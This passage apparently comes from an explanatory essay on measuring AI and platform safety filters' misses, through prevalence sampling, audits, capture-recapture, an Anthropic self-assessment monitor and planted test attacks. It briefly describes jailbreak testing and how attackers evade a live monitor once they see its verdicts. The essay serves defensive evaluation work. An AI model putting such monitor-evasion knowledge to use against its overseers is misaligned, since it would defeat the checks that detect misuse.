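Anthropic's human-feedback gap shows how hard it is to test such a claim even when the filter is off. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse there, but that doesn't show the filters were unnecessary, because all three excuses apply. The models' own refusals were still in place, attackers may not have known about the gap, and the group may have been too small to include any. If one user in 100,000 were a serious attacker, there would be about a 61% chance that the roughly 50,000 people on those platforms included none.

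Herley suggests stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. Anthropic did something close to this when it ran synthetic jailbreak prompts with and without Constitutional Classifiers. The success rate fell sharply with the classifiers, but the test could have shown that they did nothing against those prompts. Because the prompts were synthetic, applying the result to real harm still requires assuming that real attackers would do something similar.

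For common harms, companies can compare outcomes directly. Microsoft's *Accurate metrics* describes how Hotmail, the company's e-mail service, asked a random sample of users to sort their mail into spam and genuine messages. A user with 4 spam messages out of 14 had a spam rate of 29%. If Hotmail gave a new filter to a random half of such a sample and both halves received the same share of spam, that would be good evidence against the filter. Nobody can run the same experiment for biological weapons, because the harm is too rare and too serious to wait for.

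Herley's view that security measures only accumulate is a little too pessimistic for AI filters. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter because it was blocking too many harmless questions. Companies can reject a measure because of its drawbacks, even if they can never prove that it was unnecessary. This gives them another reason to measure false positives.

### Guns found and guns missed

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, offers a clear example of the difference between counting what is caught and testing what gets through. The TSA found 2,653 firearms in carry-on bags in 2015, a fifth more than the year before and the most it had ever reported. In June of that year, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a miss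 rate of 96%.

One tester set off an alarm and was searched by hand, but the screener didn't find the fake bomb taped to his back. A count of alarms would have included this as a detection. The testers could record it as a miss because they knew what he was carrying.

The tests' detection rate of 3 in 70 can't be applied to the 2,653 guns screeners found, because the testers hid their items on purpose, while most passengers caught with a gun say they forgot it was in the bag. Applying it would imply that passengers had brought about 62,000 guns, but screeners probably find a much larger share of forgotten guns than of hidden items. The count therefore mostly describes careless passengers, while the tests describe deliberate smuggling, which is what matters for terrorism. Finding a forgotten gun still has some value, since a loaded weapon in an aircraft cabin is dangerous whatever its owner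 intended.

The 96% may also overstate an ordinary terrorist's chances. John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, had called the government's testers "super terrorists" because they knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Because there were only 70 attempts, the true miss rate for tests of this kind could be anywhere from about 88% to 99%. Even an 88% miss rate is alarming, and the rising number of confiscated guns did not reveal it.

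The TSA found 4,432 guns among about 824 million passengers in 2019, and 3,257 among about 324 million in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air travel. The count fell by more than a quarter, but the rate nearly doubled, from 5.4 to 10.1 guns per million passengers. Dividing by passengers gives a much better idea of how often people bring guns to airports, but it doesn't show what share of those guns screeners find.

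Later tests produced somewhat better results. In November 2017, ABC News asked a source familiar with a new round of covert tests whether screeners had failed about 80% of the time, and the source said that was "in the ballpark". That would mean screeners went from catching about one item in 23 to about one in five, but the government classified the detailed results, so outsiders can't check whether the two rounds were equally difficult. Screeners found 6,678 guns in 2024, two and a half times the 2015 figure.

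A test can also mislead if its designers make it easy. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of fake phishing e-mails, which companies send to see whether their employees fall for them. An easy test may produce a better score but show less about whether employees would recognise a convincing message. The airport tests are persuasive partly because the testers tried hard to get through.

### What the counts are good for

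Security teams have sensible reasons to keep counting. NIST (2009) lists allocating resources among the uses of security metrics, and a raw count can be the right number for that purpose. If a filter flags 10,000 requests a month and a person needs five minutes to review each, the company needs about 830 hours of work a month, or roughly five full-time reviewers, even if nine in ten flags are false alarms. Jaquith describes how Rhonda MacLean's team at Bank of America counted changes to firewall rules to show how much work each part of the bank was creating and charge it accordingly.

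Counts can also protect a security budget when nothing seems to be going wrong. According to *When Successful Security Measures Are Taken For Granted*, executives who have seen no recent break-ins may wonder why they need a head of security, and figures showing that safeguards are active can help answer them. EDUCAUSE Review's *Security Metrics* says that metrics may decide whether a project gets funding. But a team whose budget depends on the number of blocks can raise that number by lowering the filter's threshold.

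Sudden changes in the number of blocks help teams spot attack campaigns. A filter's recall and false-positive rate seldom change from day to day unless someone alters the filter, so if blocks triple overnight, the traffic has probably changed. Someone should investigate, though the cause may be a news story, as it was with Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Jaquith recommends following suspicious events through successive stages of checking, so that a team can compare the number of ordinary visits with the number of attackers that staff have confirmed. A bank he visited in 2001 tracked this ratio regularly and had about 500,000 valid web sessions for each attacker.

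A count can also reveal a broken filter if the team knows what is normal. Schroeder and colleagues suggest establishing an average and an acceptable range, then watching for values outside it. How well this works depends on the filter's precision. Suppose the filters in both invented systems stop recognising attacks but go on making the same false positives. In the high-attack system, blocks fall from 10,000 to 980, an obvious drop. In the low-attack system, they fall only to 9,100, because most of the blocks were already mistakes. An alarm set for a 10% drop would not go off, even though the filter was missing every attack.

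The documentation for Netskope's AI application dashboard recommends the "Total Blocked" figure for spotting "periods of elevated adversarial activity" and says that a sudden spike may be a sign of a coordinated campaign. Another figure, for interactions that the filter flagged but allowed, helps with planning capacity. These are reasonable uses of a count. But the documentation also makes the much stronger claim that Total Blocked measures efficacy, and recommends it for reporting on "enforcement effectiveness" to the people responsible for compliance.

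According to the documentation, a high number of blocks relative to detections means a customer's policies are set to enforce rather than just monitor. If a customer has 1,000 detections a month and blocks 200 of them, changing every policy from "alert" to "block" would raise the number of blocks to 1,000, but the filter would detect no more attacks than before. The change might well prevent harm, since the filter would stop attacks that it previously only warned about, but it would also stop every harmless prompt among the 1,000.

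Every chart on the dashboard uses data from alerts, so a prompt that raised no alert can't appear in any of them. A customer could compare blocked and allowed interactions by application, user and type of attack, and report the results to the board in detail, without learning how many attacks the filter missed.

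## What content moderation learned from counting removals

Social media companies also publish figures drawn only from what their systems caught. Facebook, which is owned by Meta, has long publicised its proactive rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines this as the share of the content the company acted on that it found before a user reported it. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice president of integrity, wrote that the rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% when the company first published it to more than 97% by October 2021.

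A rate of 97% sounds as if almost no hate speech escapes. But posts that nobody finds appear in neither part of the fraction. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts:

| | Posts removed | Found before any report | Proactive rate | Hateful posts left up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong detection | 9,700 | 9,409 | 97% | 300 |
| Weak detection | 400 | 388 | 97% | 9,600 |
| Weak detection, and users stop reporting | 388 | 388 | 100% | 9,612 |

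In the last row, the rate reaches its maximum because users have given up reporting. Meta acknowledges the reverse case, in which better reporting by users lowers the rate. It also describes a spam attack in which 10 million posts share one malicious link. If the company detects the link before anyone reports it, the rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards, although the technology hasn't changed.

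Even people who know the definition can misstate it. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress on two consecutive days in April 2018. On the first day, he said AI flagged 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content "that we take down" before any person saw it. On the second, he said the systems could identify and take down 99% of such content "in our system", which is a claim about recall. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* credits automated flagging with detecting "94% of all violative content", but that figure almost certainly covers only the videos YouTube found.

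Meta still publishes removal counts. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it announced that it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. These figures don't show how many scam advertisements ran.

### The estimates disclosed in 2021

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of internal documents, and her lawyers filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes a 2021 study estimating that Facebook might act on "as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of violence and incitement. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* includes another document, which estimated that Facebook acted on about 2% of hate speech and predicted that it would struggle to exceed 10–20% without a major change in strategy. Kissane cites an internal figure of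 0.23% for Afghanistan.

Haugen's lawyers chose these excerpts to support a legal complaint, and Kissane notes that they leave out much context, presumably including dissenting views inside the company. Still, several documents contain similar figures, and one offers a possible reason for them. Facebook usually had people label 100,000 posts, trained a classifier on them and let it delete posts automatically at 95% precision. According to the document, this would never make "much of a dent".

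To reach 95% precision, a company may have to set the threshold so high that the classifier acts only on the most obvious cases. A filter can therefore have 95% precision, a 97% proactive rate and 4% recall. Rosen defends the high threshold, arguing that a lower one would delete posts by people who describe or condemn the hatred they have experienced.

Rosen agreed with the critics that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He wanted the public to judge Facebook by prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating material. For hate speech it was about 0.05%, having fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters. He added that besides removing posts, Facebook also shows doubtful ones to fewer people.

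His figure is consistent with the leaked ones, because his counts views and they count posts. In the weak-detection example, 9,600 hateful posts stay up. If each gets 50 views on a service with 960 million views in total, prevalence is 0.05%. If the company then halves the views those posts get, prevalence drops to 0.025% without any more removals. A count of removals can therefore miss improvements in protection as well as failures.

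### How to measure prevalence

To estimate prevalence, a company draws a random sample of views, has people label what each one showed, and calculates the share that broke the rules. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. This weighting is deliberate because, as Facebook (2018) explained, hate speech that a million people see in ten minutes does far more damage than a post that ten people see in half an hour.

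The sample includes posts that people saw before the company detected them, posts awaiting review, posts that a reviewer wrongly left up, and posts that nobody detected or reported. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) gave the company's first published estimate for hate speech, 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views.

Measuring rare violations requires large samples. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a random sample of 10,000 views contains five views of hateful content on average, but could easily contain two or nine. To estimate the prevalence to within a tenth of its true value with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 770,000 views.

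YouTube's version of prevalence, the Violative View Rate, is the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how a classifier scores each video for risk. YouTube sorts views into four bands by score, with a fifth group for videos that have no score yet. To reduce the work of measuring this rate, it samples the riskier bands more heavily, then weights each band's result by its share of all views so that the extra sampling doesn't inflate the total.

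Barnett tried the method on an invented population in which 0.2% of views were violations. The safest band held 80% of the views but received about half of the 4,000 samples drawn each day. A simple random sample would have needed about 6,800 views for the same precision.

The classifier's scores in this scheme only determine which videos reviewers sample most heavily. Reviewers also see a sample of the videos it rated safe, so they can find violations it missed. If YouTube sampled only the high-scoring videos, its estimate would leave out violations that the classifier had scored low.

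YouTube's rate fell from between 0.63% and 0.72% in late 2017, according to the NZ Herald, to between 0.16% and 0.18% in late 2020. Barnett called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". Google commissioned and paid for his review. He had no access to the underlying data or code and didn't evaluate the quality of the content reviewers' decisions. The margin of error he reports, 0.01 percentage points for recent quarters, therefore covers sampling error but not mistakes in labelling.

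Newer systems also use AI for the labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels daily weighted samples, with its labels checked against a trusted set of examples. This makes frequent estimates affordable. But if the labelling model resembles the model that filters the posts, it may miss the same violations, and the estimate will then leave them out.

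### The advisory group of 2019

Two years before Haugen's disclosures, a group of outside academics asked Facebook for more than prevalence figures. Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019) lists the group's seven members, who included specialists in law, criminology, economics and political science. Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale chaired the group. Facebook paid the members a fixed fee before they began, so the payment didn't depend on their conclusions.

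The group found Facebook's measures reasonable. Plumb (2019), writing for Facebook in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, reports that the group compared prevalence to crime statistics. Governments estimate how many people were victims of crime, but they also count the offences known to police and estimate how many went unreported. The group wanted Facebook to publish a similar range of figures.

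Its members could question Facebook's engineers and read confidential descriptions of the methods, but they had no access to user data and didn't audit the numbers. They made 15 recommendations, and Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) answers each one. Several concern the same gaps that affect AI companies' figures:

| Recommendation | Facebook's answer |
| --- | --- |
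| Publish accuracy rates | Reasonable people disagree about ambiguous posts, so the company was still looking for a suitable measure |
| Estimate the share of posts that break the rules, as well as the share of views | This would need an entirely new labelling effort and wasn't a priority |
| Report removals as a share of all violating content | This depends on the previous measure |
| Take the seriousness of violations into account | Severity is hard to measure consistently across types of violation and countries |
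| Relate prevalence to real-world harm | The enforcement report couldn't do this meaningfully, so it belonged to wider research |
| Release anonymised data behind the figures | The company was exploring ways to do so |

Recall is the share of all violating content that a company removes. Facebook's staff were estimating it for hate speech in the documents Haugen disclosed. Facebook had a technical reason not to derive recall from its prevalence sample, since a sample of views rarely includes posts that hardly anyone sees and never includes posts removed before anyone saw them. But the company could have drawn a separate sample of posts, and the public would have learned more from the leaked estimates, however rough, than it did from the proactive rate.

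Facebook also hired the accounting firm EY to audit its figures. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) describes controls over how the company prepares, calculates and reports its metrics. Such an audit can establish that Meta calculated the proactive rate as defined, but the rate still doesn't measure recall, the share of all violating content that Meta caught.

Accuracy figures took six years to appear. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the precision of removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Precision metric* explains that two people may label the same sample, and a third settles disagreements. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put average precision by mid-2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

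Meta said of the 2025 result that about one removal in ten was a mistake, and that it wrongly removed less than one in 1,000 pieces of content people produced. Mistakes look far rarer in the second figure because the denominator is everything people posted rather than only what Meta removed.

### What prevalence leaves out

Prevalence measures violations of the company's own rules, so it can change when the rules do, even if people watch the same videos as before. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight rise in the Violative View Rate to that decision.

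When a company loosens its rules and stops classifying some insults as violations, people can see more abuse while the measured prevalence stays flat. After Meta eased its moderation policies in January 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported a rise in threats and abuse against US politicians. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". They could both be right. Settling the matter would require labeling samples from before and after the change under the same rules.

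Changes in labelling can matter just as much. Meta's estimate of the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. The company said prevalence only "appeared to increase", because it had changed reviewers' training and workflows. That shift is several times larger than the sampling error Barnett reports for YouTube. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless view in 2,000 as hateful, a platform with no hate speech would report a prevalence of 0.05%.

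Prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Some of the fall may come from a change in measurement, because Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence. Over the same period, prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to world events. Even if every label were correct, prevalence would depend on what people post as well as on how well the filter works.

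A small percentage can also represent a large amount of harm. In 2020 the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, objected that daily Facebook users saw more than half a trillion hateful posts a year (Abril, 2020, *Facebook's latest efforts to combat hate speech aren't enough, ADL says*). YouTube likewise published its rate of violating views but not the total number.

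The average doesn't show who sees the material. If 0.05% of all views are hateful, but all of those views come from 1% of users who view an average amount of content, then 5% of what those users see is hateful. The advisory group asked for figures by subpopulation, and Facebook replied that its sampling method might not allow them. The average also doesn't distinguish a slur from a credible death threat.

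Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* explains that its prevalence figure covers only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. A message that refers to a victim's private humiliation may look innocent to a stranger, so the figure probably misses some of the cruellest bullying.

### Critics of transparency by numbers

Outsiders can't check any of these labels without seeing the posts. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar and former Google lawyer, has long supported transparency rules. While lawmakers were drafting them, she wrote in *Some Humility About Transparency* that aggregate data "just tell us what platforms themselves think is going on". Independent researchers need access to the content behind the decisions to find mistakes and biases, but that access raises problems of privacy and of storing illegal material.

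Keller's tentative list of the most important data began with counts of takedowns, appeals and successful appeals. But she warned that every reporting duty has drawbacks, and that companies might adopt simpler, blunter rules to make decisions easier to classify.

Keller (2024) argues in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* that large platforms increasingly treat moderation like a bank's compliance department, with standard procedures and annual audits. Regulators may favour resolution time as a measure of complaint handling because it is easy to count, but time pressure gives moderators a reason to choose whichever decision needs the fewest clicks. One moderator at a smaller platform told Keller that the team now spent too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe".

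Evelyn Douek, another legal scholar, objects to treating moderation as a series of separate verdicts. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she argues that probability is unavoidable in moderation, because a company making decisions on this scale has to choose how often it will err and in which direction. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that correcting individual errors isn't enough, and that regulation should cover the decisions a company makes before any case arises. For a filter, these decisions would include the threshold, the languages it covers and the channels it screens. Someone who appeals a bad removal can't see the threshold that caused it and thousands of similar ones.

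Keller's warning applies even to prevalence, which YouTube calls its primary metric for this work. A team under pressure to lower prevalence could narrow the rules, or show fewer people anything that resembles hate speech, including posts that condemn it. Publishing precision alongside prevalence reveals some of this only if precision covers the posts the company demoted.

### What EU law asks for

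The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) made many of these reports compulsory for services that carry or store other people's content. Companies must report how they moderate, including removals and complaints. Article 15(1)(e) also requires indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for automated moderation.

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former data scientist on the safety team at the design company Canva, shows how much an outsider can infer from counts alone. Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that wrongful removals rose at least somewhat, but as with Anthropic's bans, the appeals can't show by how much.

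Davy traces the choice of metrics to a 2020 consultation in which the European Commission asked companies what they already published. The metrics listed in its questionnaire closely resemble those in the law. The accuracy requirement is the exception, but he considers the information it has produced so far "essentially meaningless".

Part of the difficulty is that "accuracy" can mean many things. The invented low-attack system described earlier makes 9,200 errors in a million requests, so its accuracy is 99.1%. The high-attack system misses far more attacks but scores almost as well, at 98.8%. Without its filter, the low-attack system would make only 1,000 errors, all of them missed attacks, and its accuracy would rise to 99.9%.

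Companies used their own layouts for the reports until the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2835 introduced common templates. Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) for Facebook follows the articles of the law and warns that some data couldn't be limited to Facebook. The templates should make the same item easier to find in different reports, but Davy notes that the regulation didn't change what the metrics mean.

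The first reports in the common format appeared in 2026. Anthropic published one in February for May to December 2025, using one template for numbers and another for explanations. It includes violations the company detected itself and web addresses that an outside search provider blocked at its direction. The report covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the DSA, so it can't show how safe Claude is as a whole. Anthropic filled in the templates as far as it reasonably could, but says the format "is not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai".

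A standard form doesn't ensure correct entries either. The DSA also requires platforms to send the EU a record of each moderation decision, and by October 2024 the public database held more than nine billion. Keller points out that readers can see the stated reason for a removal but not the post itself. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million of these records from eight very large platforms. An article by the research programme AlgoSoc reports that X claimed in its entries to moderate only manually, although its transparency reports say it uses automated tools.

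### Posts and private answers

An AI company could use the same method as Facebook and YouTube by drawing a random sample of conversations, including those its filters allowed, and having reviewers label them. OpenAI has published prevalence estimates. The comparison with social media is a good one for fairly common problems, such as bad answers to people in distress. It is also good when people publish what an AI system made, because a platform can then sample the people who view a fake news story or an abusive image.

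The proactive rate would be even less useful for a chatbot than for Facebook. A hateful post offends people who may report it, but someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon has no reason to report the conversation. Usually nobody else sees it, so the company itself would find nearly all the misuse it acted on. Its proactive rate could therefore be close to 100% even if its detection were very poor.

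Weighting by views also doesn't make sense for an AI system's private answers. Facebook can reasonably give a post seen by one person a millionth of the weight of a post seen by a million, because the first usually does much less harm. A private answer normally has one reader, but if that reader uses it to attack a hospital's computers, the view count doesn't include the victims.

Such answers may also be too rare for random sampling to find. Suppose one answer in 100 million gives serious help to an attacker. A sample the size of YouTube's, nearly 1.5 million a year, would have about a 1.5% chance of including even one. If reviewers found none, the true rate could be as high as two in a million, or 2,000 dangerous answers a year on a service that gives a billion.

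Reviewers would also find many of these conversations hard to label. They can judge most social media posts by reading them, and Meta's estimate of bullying excludes cases that need more context. An estimate of AI misuse that excluded technical questions whose purpose is unclear could miss the most dangerous cases.

Finally, outsiders can study public posts without the company's permission, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did when it disputed Meta's account. They can't collect a random sample of strangers' chatbot conversations, and few users would want them to.

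## How to estimate what filters miss

An AI company can draw such a sample itself from the conversations its filters allowed, and have people or another model label it. The drawback is that reviewers would read strangers' private conversations, but no other method measures ordinary misses as directly.

### Random audits

Suppose a filter allowed 10 million conversations in a month. The company picks 10,000 at random, has people label each one, and finds 2 harmful ones. Each labelled conversation represents 1,000, so the estimate is 2,000 misses. Because only two harmful conversations were found, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 240 to 7,200 misses.

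To calculate recall, the company also needs to know how many attacks the filter caught. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) estimates this number by multiplying the number of flagged items by their precision, which reviewers can estimate from a random sample of the flags. If the filter blocked 5,000 conversations that month and 60% of them were harmful, it caught 3,000 attacks. With an estimated 2,000 misses, its recall was about 60%. Recall would be 29% at the high end of the range for misses and 93% at the low end.

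The same paper works with a tighter standard, a standard error of no more than 20% of the estimate. For rare events, that means labelling enough conversations to find about 25 harmful ones:

| Harmful share of allowed conversations | Conversations to label | Work at one minute each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25,000 | About 420 hours |
| 2 in 10,000 | 125,000 | About 2,100 hours |
| 1 in a million | 25 million | About 420,000 hours |

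The audit in the second row would take one person roughly a working year, which a large AI company can easily afford. The audit in the third would take more than 200 working years, so a plain random audit isn't practical for very rare harms.

A company can find more harmful conversations with the same labour by sampling suspicious traffic more heavily, as YouTube does with videos that have high risk scores. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million allowed conversations scored just below the filter's threshold. Reviewers label 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 9.9 million, and find 75 harmful conversations in the suspicious group and none in the rest. Treating all 10,000 as a simple random sample would give an estimate of 75,000 misses, which is far too high. To correct for the oversampling, the company multiplies the number of harmful conversations found in each group by the number of conversations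 each labelled one represents, which is 20 in the suspicious group and 1,980 in the rest. That gives an estimate of 1,500 misses.

One miss found in the low-scoring group would have added 1,980 to the estimate, more than all 75 found in the other group combined. By the rule of three, finding none among 5,000 is still consistent with almost 6,000 misses in that group. Oversampling therefore gives a good estimate of how many attacks the filter nearly caught, but a poor one of how many it scored as plainly harmless. It still makes the overall estimate more precise. If 1,500 of 2,000 misses are in the suspicious group, this design is about as precise as a simple random sample twice its size.

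### When the labeller makes mistakes

Few companies will have people read 125,000 conversations if a language model can do it, but the model will make errors. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test, and they often use the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the labeller recognises a share *s* of harmful conversations and wrongly marks a share *e* of harmless ones, the share it labels as harmful follows the earlier formula for a grader's reported failure rate. Solving that formula for the true share gives the correction:

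*true share = (labelled share − e) / (s − e)*

Say a model labels 10,000 allowed conversations and marks 12 as harmful, or 0.12%. Taken at face value, that means 12,000 misses in 10 million allowed conversations. But if earlier tests showed that the model catches 80% of harmful conversations (*s*) and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones (*e*), most of the 12 were probably false alarms. The corrected share is then 0.025%, or about 2,500 misses.

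The correction depends heavily on *e*, which is hard to measure when it is this small. If the company tested its labeller on 10,000 harmless conversations and saw 10 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The estimate rises to about 9,000 misses at 0.05% and becomes negative at 0.18%. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces negative results with zero, but that zero is not evidence that the filter misses nothing. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out, the formula also can't be used when *s* equals *e*, because the labeller then marks harmful and harmless items equally often.

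*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* adds that the error rates have to be unbiased for the application in question. Error rates from curated test prompts may not be, given how much false-positive rates rose when Tehabsim and colleagues moved from curated prompts to real ones. *From case counts to probability sampling*, which applies the correction to a simulated year-long epidemic, notes that the correction is unbiased in large samples only if the test's characteristics stay constant. A company that upgrades its labelling model halfway through a series therefore has to measure both error rates again, or the upgrade may look like a change in misuse.

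People can avoid the worst of this problem with little work by rereading the 12 conversations that the model marked. If they confirm 2, the estimate no longer depends on *e* and needs correcting only for what the labeller missed. Dividing 2 by 80% gives 2.5 per 10,000, or 2,500 in total, as before.

### A second detector

Running two detectors on the same traffic can also help estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 800 cases among the first detector's flags and 600 among the second's, with 400 of those cases flagged by both.

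Biologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, in a method called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, tag them, let them go and later catch a second group. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that if every animal is equally likely to be caught, the tagged share of the second catch should be close to the share of the whole population that the biologists caught the first time. In the example, the first detector found 400 of the second detector's 600 cases, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all cases, its 800 finds imply a total of 1,200:

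*total = first list × second list / overlap = 800 × 600 / 400 = 1,200*

| | Second detector flags | Second detector misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First detector flags | 400 | 400 |
| First detector misses | 200 | About 200 |

Together the detectors found 1,000 different cases, so both missed about 200. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), which deals with factory inspectors, lists the counts the method needs: defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. Each detector's total isn't enough, because the estimate also depends on the overlap. If the totals were the same but the overlap were 600 instead of 400, the estimate would be 800 cases, all of them found, and if the overlap were 100, it would be 4,800.

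The sampling error in this example is small, with a 95% range of roughly 150 to 250 missed cases. The assumption that the detectors work independently is a much bigger worry. There could really be 3,000 cases, 1,800 of which use a language or technique that neither detector recognises. If the detectors work independently on the other 1,200 and catch two-thirds and one-half of them, they would produce the same lists of 800 and 600, with the same overlap of 400. The company would calculate 200 misses when the true number was 2,000.

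Milder forms of the problem are probably common. Some attacks are so crude that any detector catches them, which increases the overlap between detectors and makes the estimated total too low. The underestimate is worse when the detectors learned from the same examples or from each other. But if one detector specialises in code and the other in prose, they overlap very little and the estimate will be too high.

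False alarms on the lists also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that when one list is complete and correct, the estimate is too large by a factor of exactly one over the other list's precision. If half the entries on that other list are false alarms, the estimate is twice the true number. The paper also describes software engineers' use of capture-recapture to estimate the defects that remain after a review. An early study applied it to 13 review sessions, but nobody knew the true number of defects, so the sessions couldn't show whether the estimates were right. Companies that use the method to estimate misuse usually won't know the true number either.

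Catching a case can also change the chance of catching it again. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), which applies a method for counting animals to two people searching separately for the same research papers, warns that the animals must not become "shy" or "tame" after handling. Banning a user has a more drastic effect, because the user then sends nothing more for a second detector to find. Both detectors should therefore score the same recorded traffic, including requests that one of them would have blocked.

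Using a random sample as the second list removes most of the worry about independence, because chance decides what the sample contains. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) compared capture-recapture estimates with those from random samples alone. In simulations with 200 people, about 20 of them infected, and a sample of 60, capture-recapture modestly reduced the standard deviation of the estimate, from 9.0 cases to 7.7. The sample still has to be big enough to contain some cases.

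### Anthropic's self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes an additional detector that Anthropic runs on Claude's conversations. After each response, a short added instruction asks Claude to state whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. Claude has just processed the conversation, so this adds little computation, less than 2% according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

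On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement between two models, which can differ from recall, the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment catches. Suppose 1,000 conversations are truly harmful and the stronger classifier flags 600 of them. If self-assessment flags 78% of those 600, it catches 468. Its recall is then 47% if it catches none of the other 400, or 67% if it catches half of them. If the stronger classifier also flags some harmless conversations by mistake, self-assessment's agreement score is higher when it flags them too.

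The false-positive rate may have the same weakness. If the stronger classifier is also used to label conversations as harmless, a harmful conversation that only self-assessment flags would count as a false positive.

According to 凤凰网, Claude learned to write these assessments from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and can inherit that model's blind spots. Comparing the two detectors' lists by capture-recapture would therefore underestimate the number of misses. However, some evidence suggests that Claude learned more than the stronger model's categories. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of those harms barely fell.

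We can learn more about the older filters from the discoveries than from the 78%. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 describes one case, in which a single API customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Anthropic reported the case to NCMEC. The case shows that the other methods had a serious gap, but we can't calculate a miss rate from it because nobody knows how much else they missed.

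It also shows that misses can be heavily clustered. On a service with a billion conversations, a random audit of 10,000 would include, on average, one of that customer's 100,000, and a reviewer would see it as an isolated violation. Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night, according to 凤凰网, and passes accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety staff. An audit should likewise group the violations it finds by account, and report the number of accounts as well as the number of conversations.

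Grouping also makes the 1% false-positive rate tolerable. One percent of 10 million harmless conversations is 100,000 false flags, too many to read one by one. But an ordinary customer is unlikely to trigger dozens of high-priority flags in a day.

Anthropic runs self-assessment in the background, where attackers can't see the verdicts. When the same system was tested as a live filter, according to 凤凰网, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which attempts failed and try something else. For the same reason, companies are better off hiding any detector they use to measure misses. Once attackers can tune their requests against it, they'll learn to evade both the filter and the detector.

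### Planted cases

None of these methods can find misuse in traffic that nobody recorded, such as the exchanges on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. A random audit drawn from the filter's own logs would have missed those platforms.

A company can estimate what its filters miss by sending known attacks through the live system from ordinary-looking accounts, in every channel that customers, contractors and staff use. It then counts how many the filter blocked, how many reached the logs and how many a reviewer saw. If the filter blocks 190 of 200 planted attacks, its recall on attacks of that kind is 95%, with an uncertainty range of about 91% to 98%. If it blocks none and the logs are empty, the filter isn't running. A handful of planted requests on each platform would have exposed the human-feedback gap within a day instead of eleven months.

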